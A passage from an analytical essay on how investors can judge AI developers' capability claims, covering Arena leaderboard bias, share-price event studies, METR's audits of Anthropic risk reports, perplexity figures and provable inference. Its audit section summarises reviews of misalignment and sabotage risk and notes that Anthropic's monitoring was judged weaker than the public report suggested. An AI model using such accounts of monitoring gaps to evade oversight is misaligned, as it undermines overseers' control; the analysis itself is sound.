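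A developer could show an investor one of these private results, which would be better evidence than most demonstrations because strangers chose the questions and did not know whose model they were judging. But the investor would need to know how many variants the developer had tested, and would have to get that number from Arena or trust the developer. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish every score and limit how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

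Arena's main protection against lucky scores is to mark a model's rating as preliminary until it has received enough new votes after release. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, and only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once. The current rule covers every model that was tested anonymously, but does not specify how many votes are enough. New votes remove the bias completely only if they replace the old ones. If Arena simply adds 3,000 new votes to the 3,000 that a developer used to choose its best variant, an average bias of ten points falls to five.

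After release, developers can also benefit from luck by offering several near-identical models, because each gets its own chance of a high rating. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's ratings from January 1, 2026. Some models rose seven places or more when their developer added a single copy, with larger gains in categories that had few votes. They propose asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models its developer had ranked above it. A lucky second copy could no longer be rated above the first, so the developer would gain almost nothing by submitting it.

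### Who pays for Arena

Arena now earns its money from companies that it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on feedback from Arena's users, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The service had brought Arena's run-rate revenue to $100 million by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. That revenue was $30 million in January. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

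When Arena announced the October round, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in actual use. But Arena has a financial reason not to offend its largest customers, as do credit-rating agencies, which depend on the companies whose bonds they rate. Its shareholders can also have conflicts of interest. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, which also backs Thinking Machines, among the existing investors that took part.

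Arena also has a strong reason to be fair, because developers would stop paying for its analyses if nobody believed its rankings. Singh and colleagues collected their data before the paid service began, so their findings cannot show whether payment affects a model's position. The service could favour paying developers even if Arena never changed a rating, because a developer that buys a detailed account of why voters preferred a rival's answers can train its next model to please those voters.

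### Indexes that run their own tests

An independently run index avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis, whose tests helped expose Reflection 70B, runs the same tests on models from different developers and combines the results into one score. Developers don't choose the tests and can't withdraw disappointing results. Other testers can also repeat a test with known questions, which isn't possible with last month's votes on Arena.

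Developers can train their models on known questions. Keeping the questions secret offers only limited protection, because a tester who uses a programming interface has to send them to the developer's computers. Arena partly avoids this problem because its users keep supplying new questions.

A model's rank on an index also depends on how the index's makers weight the tests. Suppose one model scores 80 on programming and 60 on science, while another scores 65 and 78. With equal weights, the second model leads by 71.5 to 70. If programming counts twice as much, the first leads by 73.3 to 69.3. A bank that wants help with software should use the programming score instead of the combined one. The model's settings also matter, as GPT-5's widely differing ranks showed.

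Luck affects fixed tests too. Suppose ten equally good models each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. The top score will average about 65% on a test of 200 questions and just under 63% on a test of 800. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this overstatement of the top model's ability the winner's curse and finds that halving it takes about four times as many tasks. The paper advises developers not to claim to have the best model unless their lead is larger than the likely overstatement.

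### What a high rank can tell an investor

How much private testing lowers the exposure probability, *q*, depends on how far behind the developer is. Suppose investors consider a developer strong if its model reaches a certain Arena rating, and a weak developer's model has a true rating ten points lower. With one variant and 3,000 votes, the model reaches the required rating by chance about 6% of the time, so *q* is 0.94. If the developer tests ten equally good variants and publishes the best, at least one reaches that rating about 45% of the time, and *q* falls to 0.55. With 27 variants, *q* falls to about 0.20.

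In the earlier release example with no penalty, a false claim was worth making unless *q* was above two thirds. *q* easily exceeds that threshold for a single variant but falls short for the best of ten. If Arena discards the private votes and collects 3,000 new ones after release, *q* returns to 0.94. An investor who waits until the preliminary label is removed therefore gets much better evidence than one who acts on launch day.

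If the model is truly 50 points below the line, luck will almost never lift it over, even with 27 variants. A high rating for a released model is therefore good evidence that its developer is near the front but poor evidence that it is ahead of the developers just below it, and even a real lead may last only months.

Leaderboard positions also depend on what the voters were judging. In 2025, Arena limited questions to 12,000 characters, and its users leaned towards software developers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Someone comparing two short answers can tell which is clearer but may miss a mistake in it. Arena has since begun to measure factual accuracy and longer tasks such as programming and document analysis, which are closer to the work that companies pay for. A large customer can use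 the rankings to decide which three or four models to try on its own work.

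## Whether share prices respond to model releases

Share prices are a more direct test than leaderboard rankings of whether a model release changes investors' minds, because traders lose money when they misjudge the news. But OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had no listed shares in the periods that economists have studied, so most of the evidence comes from the shares of suppliers, customers and rivals.

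### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around an event with the return one would expect from the wider market's movement. The difference is the abnormal return. In the simplest version, a researcher uses several months of earlier prices to estimate how the share usually moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return,

where α is the share's usual drift and β its sensitivity to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls 1.5% on the day a rival releases a model, the share should fall 1.8%. If it falls 5%, the abnormal return is −3.2%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives a cumulative abnormal return. More elaborate versions also adjust for company size, profitability and other traits that help explain returns.

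A single event rarely proves much. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day for no identifiable reason, it varies by about 4.9% over six days, so a move of less than 10% could easily be chance. Averaging the returns from 29 independent events cuts that uncertainty to 0.9%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its t-statistic, the average return divided by its uncertainty, is about 2 or more.

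Share prices respond only to surprises. Suppose a developer will be worth 110 if its next model is good and 100 if it disappoints, and investors think a good model is 80% likely. The shares then trade at 108. A good release raises them by 1.9%, and a bad one lowers them by 7.4%. The average response, weighted by those chances, is zero. A study that pools good and bad releases could therefore find no average effect even if investors learned a great deal from every release.

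Researchers also cannot tell from an abnormal return which feature of a release mattered, since a new model comes with a price, a licence and a marketing campaign. The return may reflect other news from the same days too. A longer window can capture slow reactions, but it includes more unrelated news.

### Companies whose shares rise with AI use

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) pooled the largest set of releases. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles roughly 2% of the world's AI use. They combined growth in text processed, money spent and active users into a weekly index running from January 2024 to April 2026. To measure companies' exposure to AI, they estimated how strongly each US share had moved with that index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for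 the market's return.

Each week they sorted the shares by exposure into five groups of about 680. The most exposed group beat the least exposed by an average of 0.6% a week. To measure this gap around releases, they listed 29 "frontier" releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers, such as xAI, Mistral and Moonshot. The table gives the average gap in percent, with t-statistics in brackets. Day 0 is the release date or the next trading day.

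| Releases and adjustment | Day −1 to day 1 | Day 0 to day 1 | Day 0 to day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, unadjusted | 1.13 (2.59) | 0.70 (1.95) | 1.73 (3.31) |
| Frontier, adjusted for the market | 1.09 (2.21) | 0.68 (1.78) | 1.23 (2.12) |
| Frontier, adjusted for six factors | 0.61 (1.62) | 0.45 (1.53) | 0.93 (1.80) |
| Other, unadjusted | 0.46 (1.49) | 0.38 (1.58) | 0.98 (2.60) |
| Other, adjusted for the market | 0.29 (0.86) | 0.19 (0.78) | 0.71 (1.75) |
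| Other, adjusted for six factors | 0.28 (1.19) | 0.15 (0.86) | 0.25 (0.72) |

The exposed shares did better after frontier releases, but the 1.73% result is not as solid as it looks. The same shares gained 0.34% a week in weeks without a frontier release, which accounts for about 0.4 points of the 1.73%. With the six-factor adjustment, the gap is significant only at the looser 10% level. Intermediate adjustments with three and five factors give about 0.7%, with t-statistics below 1.4.

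Borri and colleagues say the response to other developers' releases was weaker. But the difference between the two groups' bottom-right figures, 0.93 and 0.25, has a t-statistic of only about 1.1 if the groups are independent. Investors may care more about the best-known developers' models, but 65 releases are too few to establish that. Prices also began to move before frontier releases, perhaps because news leaked.

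The most exposed companies are a strange mixture. Among large US companies, AppLovin, which sells advertising software, has the highest average exposure, and the travel company Expedia is also near the top. The chipmaker AMD is near the bottom. An estimate from 13 weekly returns is noisy, so chance probably put some companies in the wrong group. The study is reasonable evidence that releases change investors' views about who will gain from AI, but it does not measure their views of the model's developer.

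### Open models, closed models and bond yields

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) asked whether investors respond differently to open-weight and closed releases. The study covers 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025, and examines the period from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around a set of mostly closed releases.

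Björkegren found the same for closed models and the opposite for open ones. Fifteen days after a release, 30-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below trend if the model was closed and 0.11 to 0.15 points above trend if it was open. The difference between the two is statistically significant at the 1% level, but the rise after open releases alone is borderline significant. The movements cancelled out when Björkegren pooled all 47 releases.

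The results for shares are much weaker. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, as did the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In the full sample, the difference for the S&P 500 is roughly zero, and Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. Many of these estimates are not statistically significant.

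Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how bond yields moved around releases of better and worse models, whether the models were compared by Arena rating or by distance from the best model at the time. This suggests that bond investors were not responding to how good the models were. The licence mattered more, possibly because it affects who profits from AI or which companies need to borrow to use it.

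The estimates rely on separating the effects of overlapping windows. There are 47 windows of 31 trading days over about three years, so the average day falls in about two of them. Björkegren's method assumes that the effects of overlapping windows add together, and that release dates are random with respect to everything else that moves yields. Even if the effect is real, it would not reward good developers in particular. A yield 0.15 percentage points lower saves $15 million a year on each $10 billion borrowed, but any company that borrows long-term could get much the same saving.

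### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The releases of two Chinese open-weight models coincided with much larger share price movements. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, publishing its weights 11 days later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares closing prices on January 24 and January 27 for R1, and on July 15 and July 17 for Kimi K3.

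| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The two US indexes fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies had the largest losses. Taboga attributes this to what each release implied about costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments that models read and write) of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, while Stanford's AI Index estimated $79 million for GPT-4. If leading models cost that little to build and run, developers might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

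K3 offered no such saving. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on it cost only 29% less. Taboga therefore interprets the second episode as news that another credible supplier had entered the market at existing prices. That threatened Zhipu and MiniMax, which both depend on selling models. Until then, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but they have other large businesses, and none of their shares fell more than 1.3%.

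*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, supports the cost explanation for R1 with an event study. Zhao counted how often US companies had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. From January 21 to January 28, the companies that mentioned it most gained 1.2% relative to the others, after adjustment for three factors. AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. Both results fit the cost explanation, since cheaper AI should help companies that use it and hurt those that sell it or its components.

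Taboga's figures are plain price changes with no adjustment for the market, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and the second also coincided with a broader fall in chip shares and renewed escalation of the war between the US and Iran. Other news could have offset a release's effect or added to it, so the falls aren't upper limits on the releases' effects. Zhipu and MiniMax also had no listed shares in January 2025, so the comparison can't rule out that R1 would have lowered their share prices just as much.

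Investors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from R1. The fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025 is evidence that they expected weaker demand for chips, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion, partly because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

### Whether testing moved the prices

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, a week after DeepSeek released R1. If the announcement alone had convinced investors, the shares should have fallen on January 21, the first day of US trading after the release. According to Taboga, prices moved only after adoption figures and outside analyses had spread, as one would expect if investors had waited for other people to try the model.

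Nobody could learn R1's training cost by using it. DeepSeek had published the figure for the base model in December, and later analyses raised doubts about it. Testing could still have made the figure important, because a cheap training run means little if the model is poor, and by late January many outsiders had found that R1 was good. If so, investors were responding to the model's quality, which they could check, together with a cost figure they could not.

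A simpler explanation is that many investors may not have heard of R1 until the weekend of January 26. Zhao reports that US searches for DeepSeek climbed from the release date to a peak on January 28, and that its app became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US on Sunday, January 26. The ranking showed that the app was popular, which is weaker evidence of the model's capability than a test would be.

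The reaction to K3 does not show whether investors need test results before they respond. Taboga calls the reaction almost immediate, which could mean that investors believed Moonshot's claims without waiting for tests. But Artificial Analysis published its ranking of K3 on July 17, the last day of the window, so some test results were available very quickly. Investors did not wait for the weights. After R1, they also had more reason to take a strong Chinese model seriously from the start.

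A better test would follow prices minute by minute as independent results appeared and compare releases with announcements of models that outsiders could not use. None of these studies makes that comparison, so they cannot show how much a release adds to what investors would have believed anyway.

### The developer's own shares

The relevant measure for a developer deciding whether to release a model is its own cost of capital, meaning what it must give investors for their money. A fall in Nvidia's or Zhipu's shares shows that investors learned something from a release, but the developer behind it may have gained nothing. Most other event studies also don't show whether the developer gained. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that Taiwanese shares associated with AI beat those of similar companies after news from OpenAI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026)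 found that after news about AI agents in early 2026, shares fell most at companies whose revenue was most at risk.

Even a major release may not move the shares of large technology companies. Terada (2025) found that the launch of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, although Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer. Borri and colleagues cite earlier work in which companies with more tasks that generative AI could do outperformed the rest by about 5% after the same launch. These findings can both be true because AI was a small part of the five companies' value.

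Alphabet's size also makes it a difficult case. A model that adds $30 billion to the value of a $3 trillion company should raise its share price by 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. The same gain would raise the value of a $50 billion developer by 60%.

Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) reports a clear effect for Alphabet. It covers 64 occasions when a Google model set a record on a test, and finds an average abnormal return of 2.4% from two days before to ten days after. Looking only at records sensibly keeps disappointing releases from cancelling out good ones. However, one model can set several records at once, so the study may count the same release more than once. It reports an infinite t-statistic for Microsoft's four records, which means all four returns were identical, almost certainly because it counted one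 date four times.

Counting the same release more than once would exaggerate the result for Alphabet too. If each Google release set four records, the 64 records would come from only 16 releases, and the t-statistic would drop from 3.5 to about 1.7. The same analysis finds that Microsoft's shares fell by 1.3% around OpenAI's records, which is unexpected because OpenAI is Microsoft's partner. Its conclusion that markets "don't care" also contradicts its own table.

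A release can also lower its developer's share price. Baidu's shares fell nearly 10% after it unveiled its Ernie 5.0 model in November 2025, according to GuruFocus. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the model had impressive features but might not stand out enough to improve Baidu's prospects. Alibaba's shares slipped by as much as 3.5% at about the same time, so the release may not explain all of Baidu's fall. If it explains most of the fall, investors had expected a better model, as in the example where a disappointing model cuts the price from 108 to 100.

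Zhipu and MiniMax would make the best test, because they are publicly traded and their value depends mainly on their models. Taboga measures only how their shares responded to a rival's release. Borri and colleagues include Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 in their list of releases, but they track US shares, so their results don't include either developer's share price.

### Moonshot after Kimi K3

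Moonshot was also unlisted, but it was raising money when K3 came out. Within days it was completing a round at a valuation of more than $30 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, put the valuation at $31.5 billion. The company had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars, adds that the company was already approaching investors for another round at $50 billion.

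With a lower cost of capital, Moonshot could raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. If the $35 billion includes the new money, which would fit Dina's figure, investors received 10% of the company for their $3.5 billion. At a valuation of $50 billion before any new money, the same sum would buy 6.5%.

The unexpected demand for shares so soon after K3's release suggests that the model contributed to the improvement, but it may not explain all of it. The round was nearly complete within days of the release, so it had probably been under negotiation beforehand. Moonshot had also been preparing to list its shares before K3, and its annual recurring revenue had grown from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. Sales alone can hardly explain the price, though, because at $35 billion investors were paying about 117 times that revenue, compared with less than 21 times for Anthropic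 in May.

Despite its earlier loss, Zhipu was worth more than Moonshot in September. It had a market value of $66 billion, while Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by October Moonshot had reached a valuation of about $50 billion and was planning to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. Once Moonshot's shares are trading, researchers will be able to measure how investors respond to its next model.

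## Whether audits and legal liability make private claims credible

Investors considering Moonshot could try Kimi K3 for themselves. A developer raising money on an unreleased model can't cite public reaction to it. The developer can instead let an outside body examine the model, or put its claims in a document that exposes it to lawsuits if they are false. In the earlier condition, an audit mainly raises *q*, the chance that a false claim comes to light, and legal liability mainly raises *F*, the penalty for making one.

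### What an audit has to establish

In an audit, an outside body examines a claim about a model, using access the public lacks. An investor can use the result only if the auditor knows which model produced the answers. Outsiders noticed the switch between two versions of Llama 4 Maverick because they could download the weights. By contrast, an auditor who works through an API sees only the label the developer chose.

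The auditor must also choose the questions and keep them from leaking. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, but a fifth of the test questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It then scores 68%, and investors could easily mistake the extra eight points for a lead over its rivals.

Auditors also have to publish unfavourable results. If a weak developer has a 10% chance of passing an audit, *q* is 0.9. If it quietly commissions five independent audits and shows investors only the best, it has a 41% chance of at least one pass, and *q* falls to 0.59. To rule this out, investors need to know before the test that the auditor will publish whatever it finds.

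### What a certifier gains by revealing little

Auditors have their own interests. Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 paper *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* models a certifier who can learn a seller's quality exactly. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and sellers then decide whether to hire it. In this model, a certifier with no competitors reveals as little as it can.

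Suppose firms are worth anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely, and buyers assume that a firm without a certificate is worth nothing. Buyers will then value a firm at the average, 5, if its certificate reveals nothing, so every firm, even the weakest, will pay up to 5 for one. If the certifier revealed each firm's true value, its fee would work like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model. The most profitable fee would be 2.5. Only firms worth more than 5 would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of 1.25 per firm instead of 5.

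When some products have negative value, a single certifier in Lizzeri's model reveals only whether a product is one of them. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because a strong firm prefers a certifier that will reveal how strong it is. An investor should therefore prefer an audit that reports scores to one that only awards a pass, and should want developers to have several auditors to choose from.

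AI auditors also need a developer's permission to examine its internal models. This includes METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, though it has less reason than Lizzeri's certifier to maximise its fees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the law would not let an accountant with such ties audit a company. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview, has fewer conflicts of this kind.

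METR's published work suggests that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR were selling approval, publishing such a review would not help it attract customers.

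### Model 2

Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the models it had on July 15, including an internal one called Model 2. Anthropic judged Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its best released model at the time, though worse in some areas. Staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data and longer autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release.

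This disclosure is easier to believe than most claims about internal models because a developer gains little from convincing investors that its secret model is slightly better than its public one. Regular reports of this kind could also solve part of the problem in Dye's model, where investors cannot tell a firm that has no news from one that is hiding news. If a developer has to describe every important internal model it holds on a given date, investors can infer that it had nothing much better than the models it reported.

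Outsiders could not test Model 2, and even Anthropic found its capabilities hard to measure. The company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". An auditor who repeated those tests would face the same difficulty and would need harder ones, which take time and expertise to write.

### What METR could see and publish

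METR reviewed different parts of the August report under very different terms. On October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk of serious harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could therefore judge whether the argument followed from the evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

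Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

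METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that greater access came with greater secrecy, as Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it described the missing evidence in general terms. Such an audit partly solves Arrow's problem because a trusted auditor sees the secret and competitors do not, but investors have to accept a conclusion whose basis they cannot examine. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

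*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. An investor interested in Anthropic's rate of progress would have wanted the more precise figure.

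### Whether a safety review tells investors about commercial capability

Anthropic's risk report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A safety auditor has no reason to measure a model's error rate or cost on a bank's loan applications. A finding of low risk can even be evidence of limited capability, since METR considered the risk from Anthropic's models low largely because of what they could not yet do.

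Research speed is the main exception. A developer whose AI doubles the pace of its research should produce better models sooner. Anthropic has started to publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so an outside check would make it much more credible. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams.

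A developer also has mixed motives when it reports research speed. It wants investors to think that its AI speeds up research a lot, and regulators to think that the danger is still small. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that such mixed motives can make a public statement credible even when the same statement would not be credible in private. A figure that both audiences read therefore deserves more trust than one in a private pitch. But the two incentives may not cancel out, and Anthropic's public wording erred towards caution.

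Safety auditors also rely on releases. In its March review of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations". In its May review, METR relied on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR had said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's evidence alone. No such public evidence was available for Model 2, which the public never used.

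A comparison of several developers would be more useful to an investor choosing between them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions METR noted, none of the companies withheld information important to the report's conclusions. The same arrangement could work for commercial tests, but a developer that expected to come last would have little reason to take part.

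### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and gives figures for it. Perplexity could in principle be used to compare developers' internal models without releasing them. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders used it in a wider proposal that asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

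During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p*ᵢ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. It was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

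OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Testing on private code makes it less likely that the answers have leaked into the training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of such text, and that scores are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

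Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and the figures covered the company's next internal model, which scored better than GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did so twelve days after OpenAI's post. This resembles the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, in which one firm's disclosure makes other firms' silence look bad. However, both companies gave safety as their motive, and neither was using the figures to raise money.

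Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which would make it a useful early indicator for an investor. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and assist people. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of loss with a capability index called AECI.

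| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

An investor who ranked these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's own figures, which show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

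Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. The risk of manipulation matters most to investors. Each company currently measures its loss with its own code, so investors can compare the trends in the two curves but not their levels. An auditor could make the levels comparable by running every model on the same secret text and adjusting for the different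 tokens, but the result would still leave out much of what customers pay for.

### Proving a result without publishing the model

One of the auditor's questions is which model produced an answer, and cryptography can settle it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the developer to one exact set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer then includes a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof with a computer, without access to the model.

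Researchers have been extending these methods from small models to large ones. The 2025 paper *zkGPT* reported generating a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare presented FlashProve (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token.

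Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Per chip, FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

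That would be impractical for a service with millions of users but practical for an audit. For a test of 1,000 questions at 1,024 tokens each, one chip would take about 2.6 hours to generate the proofs, and an investor's computer would take under five hours to check them. If each answer needed 50,000 tokens of reasoning and the proving speed stayed the same, generating the proofs would take a little over five days on one chip, or about half a day on ten.

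A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model before an investor chooses the questions, and later prove that the model it sells is the one the investor tested. That would have exposed the switch between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick even if Meta had released neither. But the proof would not show how many other models the developer tried, and the developer has to see the questions to answer them. The proof also would not cover everything that happens when a model uses outside tools. Anthropic warns that its paper, its formal protocol and its working code may not match exactly, so somebody still has to audit the proof system.

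Secure hardware adds much less overhead. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a record of exactly which software and model it has loaded. Encryption hides the contents from the computer's owner. In tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this slowed typical language-model requests on an H100 by less than 7%. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues proposed running the whole test inside such hardware, so that the auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions. They built a prototype using Llama 3.1.

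The weakness is that the developer may have physical access to the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The stolen keys could also undermine the protections on Nvidia's chips. An investor should therefore want a third party to hold the hardware.

| | Test through an interface | Cryptographic proof | Secure hardware |
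|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | The developer's label | Proven | The chip's signed record |
| Can the questions stay secret from the developer? | No | No | Yes, if the whole test runs inside |
| Can the developer hide a failed test? | Yes, unless a contract forbids it | Yes, unless a contract forbids it | Yes, unless a contract forbids it |
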